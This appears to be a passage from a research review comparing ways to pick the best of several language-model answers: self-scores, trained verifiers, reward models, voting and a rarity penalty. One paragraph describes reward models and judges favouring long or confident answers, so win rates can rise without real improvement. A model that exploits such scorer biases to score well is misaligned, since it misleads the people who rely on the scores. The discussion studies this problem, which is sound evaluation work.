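As with self-scores, best-of-n with the verifier beats a single attempt but loses to a plain vote on the three math tests, and a weighted vote beats both. The verifier's best-of-32 was 4% to 9% less accurate than the vote in relative terms on those tests, similar to the 4.5% shortfall that Taubenfeld and colleagues found for P(True) with ten candidates. The models, tasks and n differ, so the results can't be compared more finely, but best-of-n had the same weakness with a verifier trained directly on correctness as it has with self-scores.

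Montgomery and colleagues also tested a remedy for the problem in Kang and colleagues' last row. It averages the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

$$\text{value of answer } a = \bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the candidates that gave answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of those candidates, and $N$ is the total number of candidates. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 32 candidates, the penalty subtracts 0.87 from the average score of an answer that appears once and 0.11 from that of an answer that appears 15 times. This method was the most accurate on three of the four benchmarks and within 0.1 points of the best on the other. The same formula should work with P(True), because it is also a number between 0 and 1, but if the scores were bunched in a narrow range, the choice would depend on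 the penalty in nearly every case.

How self-scores compare with reward models also depends on which reward model is used. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used 33 reward models and language-model judges to score answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The share of questions on which a scorer picked a correct answer varied by up to 37.5% across scorers. With differences that large, a self-score could beat one reward model and do much worse than another. Weighting the scorers by their accuracy did up to 11.2 points better than averaging them equally, so a self-score might be most useful in combination with other scores, especially since different judges make different mistakes.

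### Answers with no answer key

All of these comparisons use math, code or multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the result. The quality of a summary or a piece of advice is a matter of judgment. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models for use with best-of-n selection on helpful dialogue and Reddit summaries. They measured success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the new model's response to the base model's. The judge was separate from the reward model that chose the responses, because that reward model had already scored the chosen responses highest.

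A separate judge helps only if its errors differ from the reward model's. If both give higher scores to long or confident answers, the win rate can keep rising while the answers get no better for readers. Leng and colleagues found that reward models do tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. A test of self-scores would have the same problem if the judge were closely related to the answering model. A convincing test is harder to set up for open-ended tasks than for math, so the lack of evidence that self-scores fail on open-ended tasks shouldn't reassure anyone.

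Voting isn't available as a fallback either. The nearest evidence is from program writing, where answers also rarely match but tests can check them. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty chose better programs as the number of candidates grew, with models of both 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In Gui and colleagues' study, the reward models with bad tails all failed on code. The two studies used different benchmarks, so this is only a hint that scores from the answering model may hold up better on code. Yu and colleagues' penalty for unusual answers doesn't need matching answers, so developers could in principle use it on essays, but its published tests cover only reasoning questions with known answers.
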